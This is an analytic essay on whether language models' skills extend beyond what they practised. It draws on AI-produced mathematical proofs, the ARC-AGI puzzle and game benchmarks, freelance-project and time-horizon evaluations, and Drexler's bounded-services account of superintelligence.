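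Human direction still made a difference on at least one problem. In October Zhao Song and Xinzhi Zhang of Microsoft proved the KLS conjecture, which says roughly that the best flat cut through a convex body is worse than the best cut of any shape by at most a constant factor, in any number of dimensions. Their agents explored more than 100 approaches and helped find a promising criterion. Song and Zhang then noticed that it could be applied recursively, using each result to sharpen the previous estimate. According to *ИИ помог доказать 31-летнюю математическую гипотезу многомерной геометрии* (2026), attempts without human involvement failed with a comparable number of tokens. That comparison covers only one problem, though, and OpenAI's model solved hundreds without a mathematician directing it.

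### New answers in a practised field

People had written hundreds of books and papers on what would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, but none contained a proof. A sceptic therefore can't explain the model's success here, as one usually can, by saying that the answer, or something very like it, was in the training data.

The proofs are still compatible with premise 1, that a model's skill follows from practice on a task or its close relatives, but only if "close" is read very broadly. Few subjects offer more practice than mathematics. Its archives hold finished proofs and commentary, and a computer can generate new exercises and mark them. A sceptic can therefore say that each famous theorem was new but that the steps leading to it resembled steps the model had practised. But if a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture counts as a close relative of earlier proofs, then the close relatives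 of textbook exercises include problems that no specialist had been able to solve, and the premise limits a model only on tasks outside the fields it has practised.

Besides helping in training, automatic checking helps models write long proofs. In the Tower of Hanoi, small errors compounded until the models failed, and a proof of 17 million lines has far more places where errors can occur. Lean rejects a faulty step, so the model can retry it before building on it. Completing a very long proof then depends more on repeated attempts than on near-perfect reliability.

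But the models don't depend on Lean for every result. Many of the October manuscripts have no Lean version, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports OpenAI's warning that some of these could contain errors. OpenAI withdrew three of them within days.

If each of the 372 families stands for one solved problem, the model solved about 9% of the 4,000 problems it attempted. That is a remarkable result for problems that mathematicians had left open, given that the model spent three hours on each. The failures also show that its mathematical ability has limits, and knowing what the unsolved 91% have in common would help both sides.

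### The charge that the results were "conceptually stale"

In September, between the Navier–Stokes announcement and the October release, Thane Ruthenis argued that every AI result in mathematics so far had been "conceptually stale". In Ruthenis's view, the models had found counterexamples and other constructions that were very laborious to assemble, but had built them using known pieces and methods. Ruthenis saw nothing comparable to move 37, which surprised experts when AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol in 2016.

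Ruthenis's main evidence was the order of the achievements. New ideas can be small, so if inventing them were just a harder version of what models already do, one would expect models to have produced some small ones before a result as large as Navier–Stokes. Their absence suggested to Ruthenis that LLMs lack the ability to invent ideas, or are at least persistently bad at it.

The test of reinforcement learning on a problem that needs a new idea is whether it can lead a model to that idea in a feasible amount of time. Ruthenis granted that the claim that enough training should eventually force a model to find the idea sounds plausible, but answered that a program generating random proofs would also find a proof eventually.

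A weakness of the argument from order is that the lack of small ideas may partly reflect what companies were looking for. They gave their models famous questions with definite answers, because a computer can check those answers and the public notices them. Nobody has an automatic check for a good definition. A small, useful idea in the middle of a failed attempt would earn no reward, and probably nobody would read it. Ruthenis could fairly respond that models won't learn to produce what training doesn't reward.

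Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who took part in the same discussion, proposed judging mathematical work by whether other mathematicians have to build new knowledge to understand it. Mathematicians build new knowledge when they enter an unfamiliar field, spend weeks or months confused, and come out with new ways of thinking and often new words. Byrnes distinguishes this from learning a fact that fits straight into what one already knows, such as the name of Uzbekistan's energy minister. He thought that great work by the best mathematicians requires everyone else to build new knowledge, but that AI proofs did not, because mathematicians with the right background could see at once what the model had done.

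He made exceptions for proofs that are hard to follow only because the company hid the model's reasoning or the explanation is bad. These exceptions are reasonable, since a muddled account of a simple idea can also take months to understand. But they make the criterion hard to apply to the next results, nearly all of which were badly explained.

### Unique Games

The first serious test came within a month. A unique game is a list of constraints on pairs of variables, in which the value of either variable leaves only one acceptable value for the other. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, a computer can find it quickly. The Unique Games Conjecture concerns games that one can almost satisfy. For any small ε and δ, if the variables can take enough different values, it is NP-hard to distinguish

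games where some assignment satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the constraints

from

games where no assignment satisfies more than a share δ.

NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

Proofs of such statements typically encode each variable's value as a long string, redundant enough that checking a few positions will expose most false entries. The standard choices are the "long code" and a more compact version, the "short code". Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, read OpenAI's paper on the evening of its release. She reported that the proof used neither code, but "a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction. Aaronson (2026), who is married to her, reports her reaction in *The Mathocalypse* and also points out that the model's faster method of multiplying matrices takes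 a completely different approach from earlier record-holding methods.

Moshkovitz's verdict is hard to reconcile with Ruthenis's claim that the results all consist of known pieces, because few people would be more likely to recognise the code if it had appeared before. But the verdict was a first impression, and people had been making progress on related problems. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own when rumours of an AI proof spread.

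The result is less clear by Byrnes's criterion. Moshkovitz struggled with the paper, but she blamed much of this on the writing. The paper cited earlier work without explaining why it applied, and she had to ask Astra to assemble two central claims from pieces scattered through the text. She also suspects that a proof with a more natural code may exist. If somebody finds one, the model's code could turn out to be unnecessary rather than a useful concept.

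### The two Riemann proofs

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros help determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The zeros that matter have real parts between 0 and 1, and Riemann conjectured that the real part is always 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that every real part is at most c, for some fixed c below 1. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a region that narrows as the imaginary part grows.

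Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's proof of the weaker statement. He said people had toyed with them but perhaps lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity" to combine them. His first impression of the full Riemann proof was that it used "completely different ingredients", according to Hindustan Times.

The quasi-Riemann proof fits Ruthenis's description fairly well, but it also shows that existing methods could prove a result Keating had not expected to see in his lifetime. This weakens the sceptic's case for premise 3, because a system that only recombines what it knows could still solve problems that people assumed would need a new theory. According to Understanding AI, Terence Tao of UCLA said in March that proving the Riemann hypothesis would require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas nobody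 had linked. Finding such a connection would itself be a form of recombination.

ChatGPT had already done this on a smaller scale. An amateur used it to solve a 60-year-old problem that specialists had always approached with the same first few steps. The model used a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had thought to apply to this problem, as Tao explained in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. The result is somewhere between a routine construction and a new concept, and it doesn't clearly fit either Ruthenis's or Byrnes's account.

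The full Riemann proof is the better candidate for new ideas, but one can't credit them all to Claude. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement about equations in finite number systems. Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial of degree d that vanishes at least m times over at each of an equation's N solutions. A polynomial that isn't zero everywhere has at most d zeros, counted with repetition, so

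m · N ≤ d, and therefore N ≤ d/m

Mathematicians differentiate the polynomial to show that it vanishes m times at a point, but whole numbers have no direct equivalent of differentiation. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he found a substitute, a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that Claude suggested the square root of X, a quantity in the argument.

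On this account, the idea that most resembles a new concept came from a person who had wanted to solve the problem since college. But Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out. He warned that his summary of those parts might make no sense. Nobody can yet say how much of what struck Keating as different came from Alpöge and how much came from Claude. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thought it was too early to tell whether the proof was a deep advance in theory or used existing techniques.

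The proof's length tells us little about its depth. Claude's description in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge declined to post. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that within days, other people had reduced the Lean code from 17 million lines to about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original. Most of the material that made the proof unreadable was therefore unnecessary, and Alpöge expects much of the remaining argument to be unnecessary too, once someone finds a simpler route. According to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, some Fields Medal winners were beginning to understand the proof by early December. How long they take to understand the shorter version will be a fairer test of Byrnes's criterion than anyone's struggle with the original.

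### Other candidates for a new concept

Claude's proof that VP ≠ VNP, from late November, avoids part of this problem because it came with a 70-page paper that people can read. Leslie Valiant asked in 1979 whether certain easily defined polynomials need an impractical number of additions and multiplications to compute. Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, told Globes in *Approaching super-intelligence* that no human mathematician would have thought of the tools Claude chose. He compared the moment with AlphaGo Zero, whose moves had seemed alien to Go experts. Shashua has an interest in the comparison, because his own AI company, doubleAI, had recently announced that it had solved a well-known open problem in graph theory. The unexpected choice of tools may again be a new connection rather than a new concept.

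The Poincaré result seems to combine established methods with new ideas, as most good papers by human mathematicians do. One of the papers builds its spaces by established methods and distinguishes them from the ordinary sphere with a calculation that Mikhail Khovanov devised in the 1990s. Ciprian Manolescu of Stanford said that the proof contains new ideas and partly builds on his own work, according to 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026).

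OpenAI's Lean proof of the same result takes a different route from the papers. Earlier, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge had found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). A reader who finds the ideas in one version stale may therefore not have judged the ideas in the other.

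In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis offers a more practical standard than first impressions. He says that the real innovation in one of his early papers was two definitions rather than a theorem. The definitions later helped him resolve a classical problem and became part of the language of a 700-page book. By that standard, the question is whether people start using an AI's constructions on problems other than the one it was given. OpenAI says that the unit-distance result has already inspired further work. A few months is too little time to tell for the October code and the ingredients of the Riemann proof.

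Still, Moshkovitz's testimony suggests that Ruthenis's September generalisation is out of date. The evidence now favours the view that models sometimes produce ideas that are new to experts, but it doesn't show that they can do so reliably or recognise which of their ideas are worth keeping. So far, models have mostly worked on questions that people chose, and choosing good questions and definitions is a large part of what mathematicians mean by building a theory.

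### General-purpose models with a lot of practice

The proofs would be little evidence about LLMs in general if they came from systems built separately for mathematics, as DeepMind's AlphaProof was. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the source of the company's October results only as an "internal frontier model", which it links to the Navier–Stokes proof. The earlier evidence points towards general-purpose models. GPT-6 Astra is a commercial product that does many other things. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* reports that the model behind the unit-distance result was not built for the problem, and that a mathematician later got the public ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the discovery. Anthropic's proofs came from versions of Claude.

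The approach goes back at least to July 2025, when an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It wrote its proofs in ordinary language without tools. Jerry Tworek, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the model had received "very little IMO-specific work". He also said the same reinforcement learning system had produced the company's general agent and its entry in a programming contest (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, 2025).

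A general-purpose model may still have had far more practice in mathematics than in anything else. Early in 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that models were better in some areas, such as optimisation, where he believed OpenAI's own experts had generated a lot of data. He said they were "just not that good" in algebraic geometry and number theory. Premise 1 predicts this difference. By November, Claude had helped to prove the most famous conjecture in number theory. Either the companies had added a lot of practice in number theory, or skill had carried over from other parts of mathematics. The second explanation would be evidence against premise 2, but outsiders can't tell which is right without knowing what the models trained on.

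### From proofs to other work

The October results cover number theory, operator algebras, statistical physics and theoretical computer science, and a single fixed procedure produced most of the results. This breadth is impressive, but in all these subjects a solution is an argument from stated assumptions, which a careful reader or a program can check without experiments or observations. The results are therefore little evidence of what models can do in medicine or materials science, which, according to the Hindustan Times, have nothing comparable to the proof-checking program Lean.

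Early reports from physics are mixed. According to Defector, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens in an unsuccessful attempt to get a realistic quantum theory of gravity. This is weak evidence of a limit, because physicists have also failed at it for most of a century. Failure at something that competent people do routinely would be stronger evidence. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could still struggle to plan a wedding even after solving the hardest problems in mathematics.

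OpenAI could test directly whether a model's gains from mathematical training carry over to other work. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the company said in September that a model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training. Developers normally save copies of a model during training, so OpenAI could give copies from the start and end of that month the same unfamiliar tasks in management, law or laboratory planning, and have people grade the work without knowing which copy had done it. If that month's training was mostly mathematical and the later copy did much better, mathematical practice would have improved a more general ability. If the two copies did about equally well, the gains would have been limited to mathematics.

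## How well do models handle work they have not practised?

Outsiders can test finished models on unfamiliar or messy work, such as games without instructions or paid freelance projects. Scores on both rose steeply in 2026. Ability learned elsewhere may have carried over, or developers may have added practice on similar work. Either could produce the same scores, so interpreting them requires looking at how each test works and what the models may have practised.

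### Skill and the efficiency of learning it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that AI researchers had been measuring the wrong thing. They measured skill at particular tasks, such as chess. But a developer can get almost any level of skill at one task by supplying enough practice or enough built-in knowledge, and the system may be no better at learning anything else. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his definition is

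intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is high when the test differs a lot from the practice. Suppose two players reach the same strength at a new board game, one after 50 games and the other after five million. They would score the same on a test of skill, but by Chollet's measure the first player is far more intelligent, provided both began with the same knowledge.

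This changes what premise 1 has to claim. People also become skilled through practice, so learning this way is not a weakness in models. The premise has to address how much practice a model needs and how different the next task can be from those it has practised.

### Puzzles on a grid

Chollet designed his puzzles to measure this directly. A task in the first set, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each at most 30 by 30 cells. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The coloured cells might fall as if pulled by gravity, or everything except the largest shape might disappear. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so remembering one solution doesn't help much with the next.

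People find these tasks easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every one. An average task takes a person about 30 seconds. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but requires several steps of reasoning, and its average task takes about five minutes. Between two and ten ordinary people tried each ARC-AGI-2 task, and at least two solved it. Some people can therefore solve each task without training, but a typical person might not solve them all.

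The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes machines' past attempts at the puzzles. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. For years, language models barely improved on the puzzles as they grew larger, and those that answer without reasoning still did poorly in March 2026. In 2024, test-time training, which briefly trains the network on a puzzle's examples before it answers, reached 53.5%. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3, improved scores the most. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

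The foundation, which designed the puzzles, did not take this progress as evidence of general reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know enough about it and a computer can check their answers exactly. It adds that human reasoning isn't limited by knowledge of a field in this way. This overstates the difference, since people also reason worse about unfamiliar subjects, but the claim about models is a clear statement of premise 1.

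### Games without instructions

The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Its tasks are small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy enough to teach the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers used no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and tried to avoid resembling existing video games. They also checked whether one program could solve two games. If it could, and was less than half as long as two separate programs, the games were probably too similar.

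Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. A typical successful attempt took about eight minutes. Designers reworked or dropped games that people couldn't finish, so the benchmark contains only games that some people can finish. Choosing games that models could finish would have made people look worse.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs:

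level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took and h is a typical number for people who finished the level on their first attempt. A model scores 1% on a level if it takes 100 actions where people take ten, and 25% if it takes twice as many as people do. Later levels count for more, so a model that finishes only the first three of five levels, using as many actions as people do, gets 40% for the game.

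At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also stayed below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. Within four months of that, several models had almost perfect scores under one of the two ways of running the test:

| Model | Carries forward only its own notes | Also keeps its earlier reasoning |
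|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures come from ARC Prize and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the reasoning it writes down after each move. The second set-up uses the memory features that each company sells with its models, which keep earlier reasoning and summarise it when it gets too long.

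OpenAI had complained about the standard set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with the two settings switched on. That is nearly five times the official 7.8%, rather than the three times in the title, so the two figures probably come from different sets of games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's reply that general features available to every customer are acceptable, but software built for the benchmark is not. This seems the right place to draw the line, since a person playing the games also remembers their reasoning from one move to the next.

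With its reasoning kept, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models that solved a game to need much more exploration than people. Instead, once a model understood the rules, it played about as efficiently as a person. However, the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while a person who solved a game earned about $18 for it.

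Astra's approach is hard to describe as retrieving stored answers. In its notes, it invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, which cell controlled which mechanism and what order to move things in. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, added rules for combat when it met guards, then modelled the patrols and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

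### Did the models practise for the test?

ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes during the game but not what it did in training, although Chollet's formula puts all of that experience in the denominator. A model that had practised on a million similar games could therefore get full marks on ARC-AGI-3 and still count as a slow learner by the definition that inspired the benchmark.

Developers have probably trained on puzzles like these. While testing Gemini 3 on the older grid puzzles, the foundation noticed that the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC tasks use that code, but the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor ARC. Developers can also have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that something like this has already happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether deliberately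 or not.

Even a very small network can score well on a test after practising that kind of task. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter network that trained only on ARC data, for about four hours on a single chip, and solved 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test tasks. It solved about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder rules. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 can therefore come from a skill that carries over poorly even to a similar test.

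Doing well on the grid puzzles also does not ensure success at the games. In the foundation's results, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Inkling scores 2.6% and Sonnet scores 72.4%. Differences in the test set-up might account for some of that gap. But if the grid puzzles measured a general ability to handle novelty, two models with such similar scores on them should not be 70 points apart on another test of novelty.

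The closest thing to a direct test involved Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after ARC-AGI-3 and its format had become public. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and that its total score was about level with those of Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this was consistent with training on data from the same genre.

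Greg Kamradt, who helped to build ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result on one game could be an isolated failure, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later stressed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole, though by a smaller margin. He expects this kind of test to develop as coding tests did, with developers focusing on the best-known benchmark first and then covering more unusual cases as other researchers supply them. That would be consistent with premise 1, though the range of work covered by training would keep growing.

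Both explanations could be true. The foundation deliberately made its private games different from the public ones, so practice on the public games could not have taught Astra the rules it had to discover in the private ones. If practice on lookalike games explains its success, then that practice taught it how to learn new games across a whole genre, which is a much broader skill than knowing any particular game.

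Success on ARC Prize's games may not extend much further. ARC Prize points out that every game has fixed rules, a definite goal and a narrow format. It also says that a perfect score doesn't prove that a system is an AGI. Success can be uneven even within the benchmark. One hand-built helper raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing ideas instead of applying known ones.

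### Paid freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested models on real jobs instead. They collected 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on the website Upwork who had already done the work for a client. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, game development, video and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's brief and the files the freelancer received. Three people compare its work with the freelancer's, and each decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. These judges reached the same verdict about 94% of the time. The agent's score is the share of projects for which at least two of the three say yes.

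The projects are much longer than most test tasks. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of them, or about six projects. It would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so the projects it completed were cheaper than average.

The judges' comments on about 400 attempts show that 46% were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% included corrupted or unusable files. (One attempt could have several faults.) An agent might deliver an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, or draw a house that changed shape from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues attributed many failures to agents being unable to check their own work, especially when that meant looking at a moving or interactive product. The successes were mostly in sound and image generation, report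 writing and code for interactive charts.

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The rise from six projects to nearly a hundred in 13 months is very large, and the work is far less tidy than a puzzle.

Fable 5.2 still fails to match the freelancer on almost three projects in five. The faults listed in 2025 came from agents that failed nearly every project, so the remaining faults may be different. A breakdown of the new results by trade would help explain the rise. Gains mostly in trades for which companies had built training environments would suggest wider practice, while similar gains in trades that nobody had trained for would be evidence of transfer. All but ten of the projects are private, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers, but the kinds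 of work are public and a developer can easily commission more of each for training.

GPT-6 Astra learned new games with fewer actions than a typical person, but it failed about four-fifths of the freelance projects. This gap is weak evidence against a general ability to learn, because the tests measure different abilities against different groups of people. The games measure how quickly someone learns a small new thing, and the players were members of the public playing them for the first time. The freelance index measures professional skill, and the freelancers were specialists with an average of more than 2,300 paid hours on Upwork. Most of the game players would also fail at an architect's job, because people usually take years to acquire professional skill.

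Even a perfect score on the index would leave many kinds of work untested. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see whether the result succeeds, because it is hard to test fairly. For the same reasons, such work is hard to turn into training tasks, so the index leaves out some of the jobs on which premise 1 predicts the worst results.

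### Longer tasks

The evaluator METR measures something slightly different, which is how long a task a model can complete. It records how long skilled people take over each task, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

p(success) = σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the same function that Epoch AI's index uses to turn a number into a value between 0 and 1. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, so a long horizon doesn't mean the model is reliable at that length. If h is one hour and β is 0.6, the model completes about 80% of 12-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

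METR first tested models mostly on software tasks. Its 2025 study found that the length of the tasks models could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By late 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Software was one of the stronger areas. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), METR estimated time horizons from other benchmarks. They were roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more for software, mathematics contests, science questions and competitive programming. For operating a computer by looking at the screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, although growing at a similar rate. METR suspected that poor tools caused some of that shortfall. These figures are too old to show how large the gap is now, but they show that a model with a two-hour horizon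 on one kind of work can have a two-minute horizon on another.

Either transfer or added practice could explain the growth. Fewer errors per step would lengthen the horizon for every kind of work, which would be transfer. But horizons in software and on screen-based tasks could also grow at similar rates because developers were adding practice in both.

### Judging research

Research judgement is harder to practise, because nobody can check quickly whether an idea was worth pursuing. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), models were given 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and had to pick the one experts preferred in each pair. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs. The estimate for people was 77%, so experts don't always agree with each other either, and no model could be expected to score close to 100%.

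A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would usually score within about five points of 50%, and would score 60% or more about once in 30 or 40 attempts. The best model's result is therefore only weak evidence that it has any research judgement of this kind, particularly since several models were tested. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

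The same models were setting records on other tests. Between August and November, their scores on games and freelance work rose sharply, but their scores on this test did not. Premise 1 predicts this pattern for a skill with little practice material and no automatic check. However, one small test is weak evidence. The experts' preferences might reflect the fashions of a small field, in which case a model could disagree with them for good reasons. A better test would be to pursue both choices and see which research succeeded, but that takes years.

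### How much practice people need

People become competent at new work with far less material than models get. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words. A training set of 10 trillion tokens is tens of thousands of times larger.

In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng writes that even after reading the public web, a model may still struggle to use simple websites reliably or to write in a style that many editors could pick up. To fix such a weakness, a company has to find or generate a lot of data on the subject, or build many environments where the model can practise a narrow set of tasks. Ng thinks people generalise more widely because they keep learning from feedback, perhaps because they represent sights and sounds better, and because of other mechanisms nobody understands yet. He calls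 the companies' process piecemeal, but he expects it to keep producing rapid progress, helped by the limited generalisation that models do have.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He imagined one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every known technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, only more so. He doubts that evolution explains why people generalise better, because they also quickly learn mathematics and programming, which did not exist until very late in human evolution.

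The later ARC-AGI-3 results complicate this, because GPT-6 Astra learned from less experience than people did within a single game. The inefficiency that Ng and Sutskever describe lies mainly in training, where changing the weights takes huge numbers of examples. This slow training can still produce a model that learns quickly from its prompt, as GPT-3 did. The freelance and research results don't show whether this quick learning works on tasks far from the training data, because neither measured how much a model improves with a few hours of experience in an unfamiliar trade.

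### Learning on the job

A model can learn from its prompt only what fits in it. One screen in the ARC-AGI-3 test has 4,096 cells. At one token per cell, a million-token prompt would hold 244 screens, and a single level can take 50 actions. The test's designers found that just keeping recent screens quickly used up a model's memory.

GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points lower when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write than when its earlier work was kept. With only its notes, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. With its earlier work kept, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. So Astra could work out the games well enough, but it was much worse at deciding what it would need to remember.

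Better record-keeping can make up for some of this. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won a prize in the foundation's 2026 competition for a system that stores everything a model saw and did and lets the model search that record with code. The same method would let an office agent look up what a customer said in March. It helps less with skills that are hard to write down, such as judging when a paragraph is too long. An editor gets better at this over hundreds of paragraphs without writing down a rule. A model with frozen weights can reread those paragraphs for each new task, if they fit in its context window, but it doesn't carry any improvement over to the next one.

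Continual learning would remove that limit by changing the weights. Test-time training already changes them, but only for the length of one puzzle. Sutton and Javed are working at Oak Lab on the unsolved problem of making such changes last without damaging older skills.

Companies retrain their models often. OpenAI released GPT-6 on 2 September and GPT-6.2 eleven weeks later. A developer can train each new version on tasks the last one did badly, so in that sense its products improve with experience, as long as someone notices the weakness and collects the data. A law firm with its own clients and habits gains little from this unless it hands over its records and the developer thinks they are worth training on.

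## Could enough practised skills add up to superintelligence?

When developers retrain a model on whatever it last did badly, they add skills one at a time. Even if the sceptics are right that models improve only in this way, and that no skill extends far beyond what the model has practised, a developer might still get superintelligence by training a model on nearly every kind of task people do. Under premise 3, that would not be enough, because a superintelligence must also handle tasks for which no practice was available.

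### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a version of this idea when LLMs could still do very little. He expected companies to build AI services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating documents. They would keep adding services until the collection could do what others expected from a single superintelligent agent.

Drexler's main comparison was with large organisations. A chemical company needs people who know organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations, but nobody has to know all four. These subjects have little to do with each other, so different people can learn them at the same time. A manager can coordinate the specialists without knowing most of what they know, and together they can do things that no individual could.

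His picture of the result resembles the map of circles around practised tasks. Each service is a tile that covers part of the space of possible tasks, and a request goes to the nearest tile. If a request falls into a gap where nobody has built a service yet, it goes to a service that develops new ones. This takes more time and resources because it involves gathering data and training, but the new service can then handle similar requests.

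This is compatible with premises 1 and 2, because the collection of services can grow to cover whatever people ask of it even if every service is as limited as the sceptics say. Premise 3 would then be false, as long as the service that develops the others works on almost any subject.

### Why a single system might do better

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubted that weak services would combine well enough to compete with a unified system. He used his own essay as an example. He had formed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas from conversations and reading, and kept revising it as he wrote. He found it hard to see how a service for understanding ideas would pass such an impression to a service for writing essays. Ngo also pointed out that people use mostly the same mental faculties for different tasks, so building those faculties once would probably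 be more efficient.

Something also has to decide which services to use for a new job, and in what order. Ngo thought this would require a broad understanding of the world. If learning stays tied to practice, this is a serious problem for Drexler's proposal, because the coordinator will not have practised coordinating a new job. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the coordinator from bounded services too, and that the two of them would then disagree about how well this would work.

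In a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Rohin Shah (2019) objected that deep learning usually works better when developers train one network on a whole task than when they design the parts by hand. Training on the whole task had already worked better in computer vision and language processing. Shah expected AI services to come first and a single general system later.

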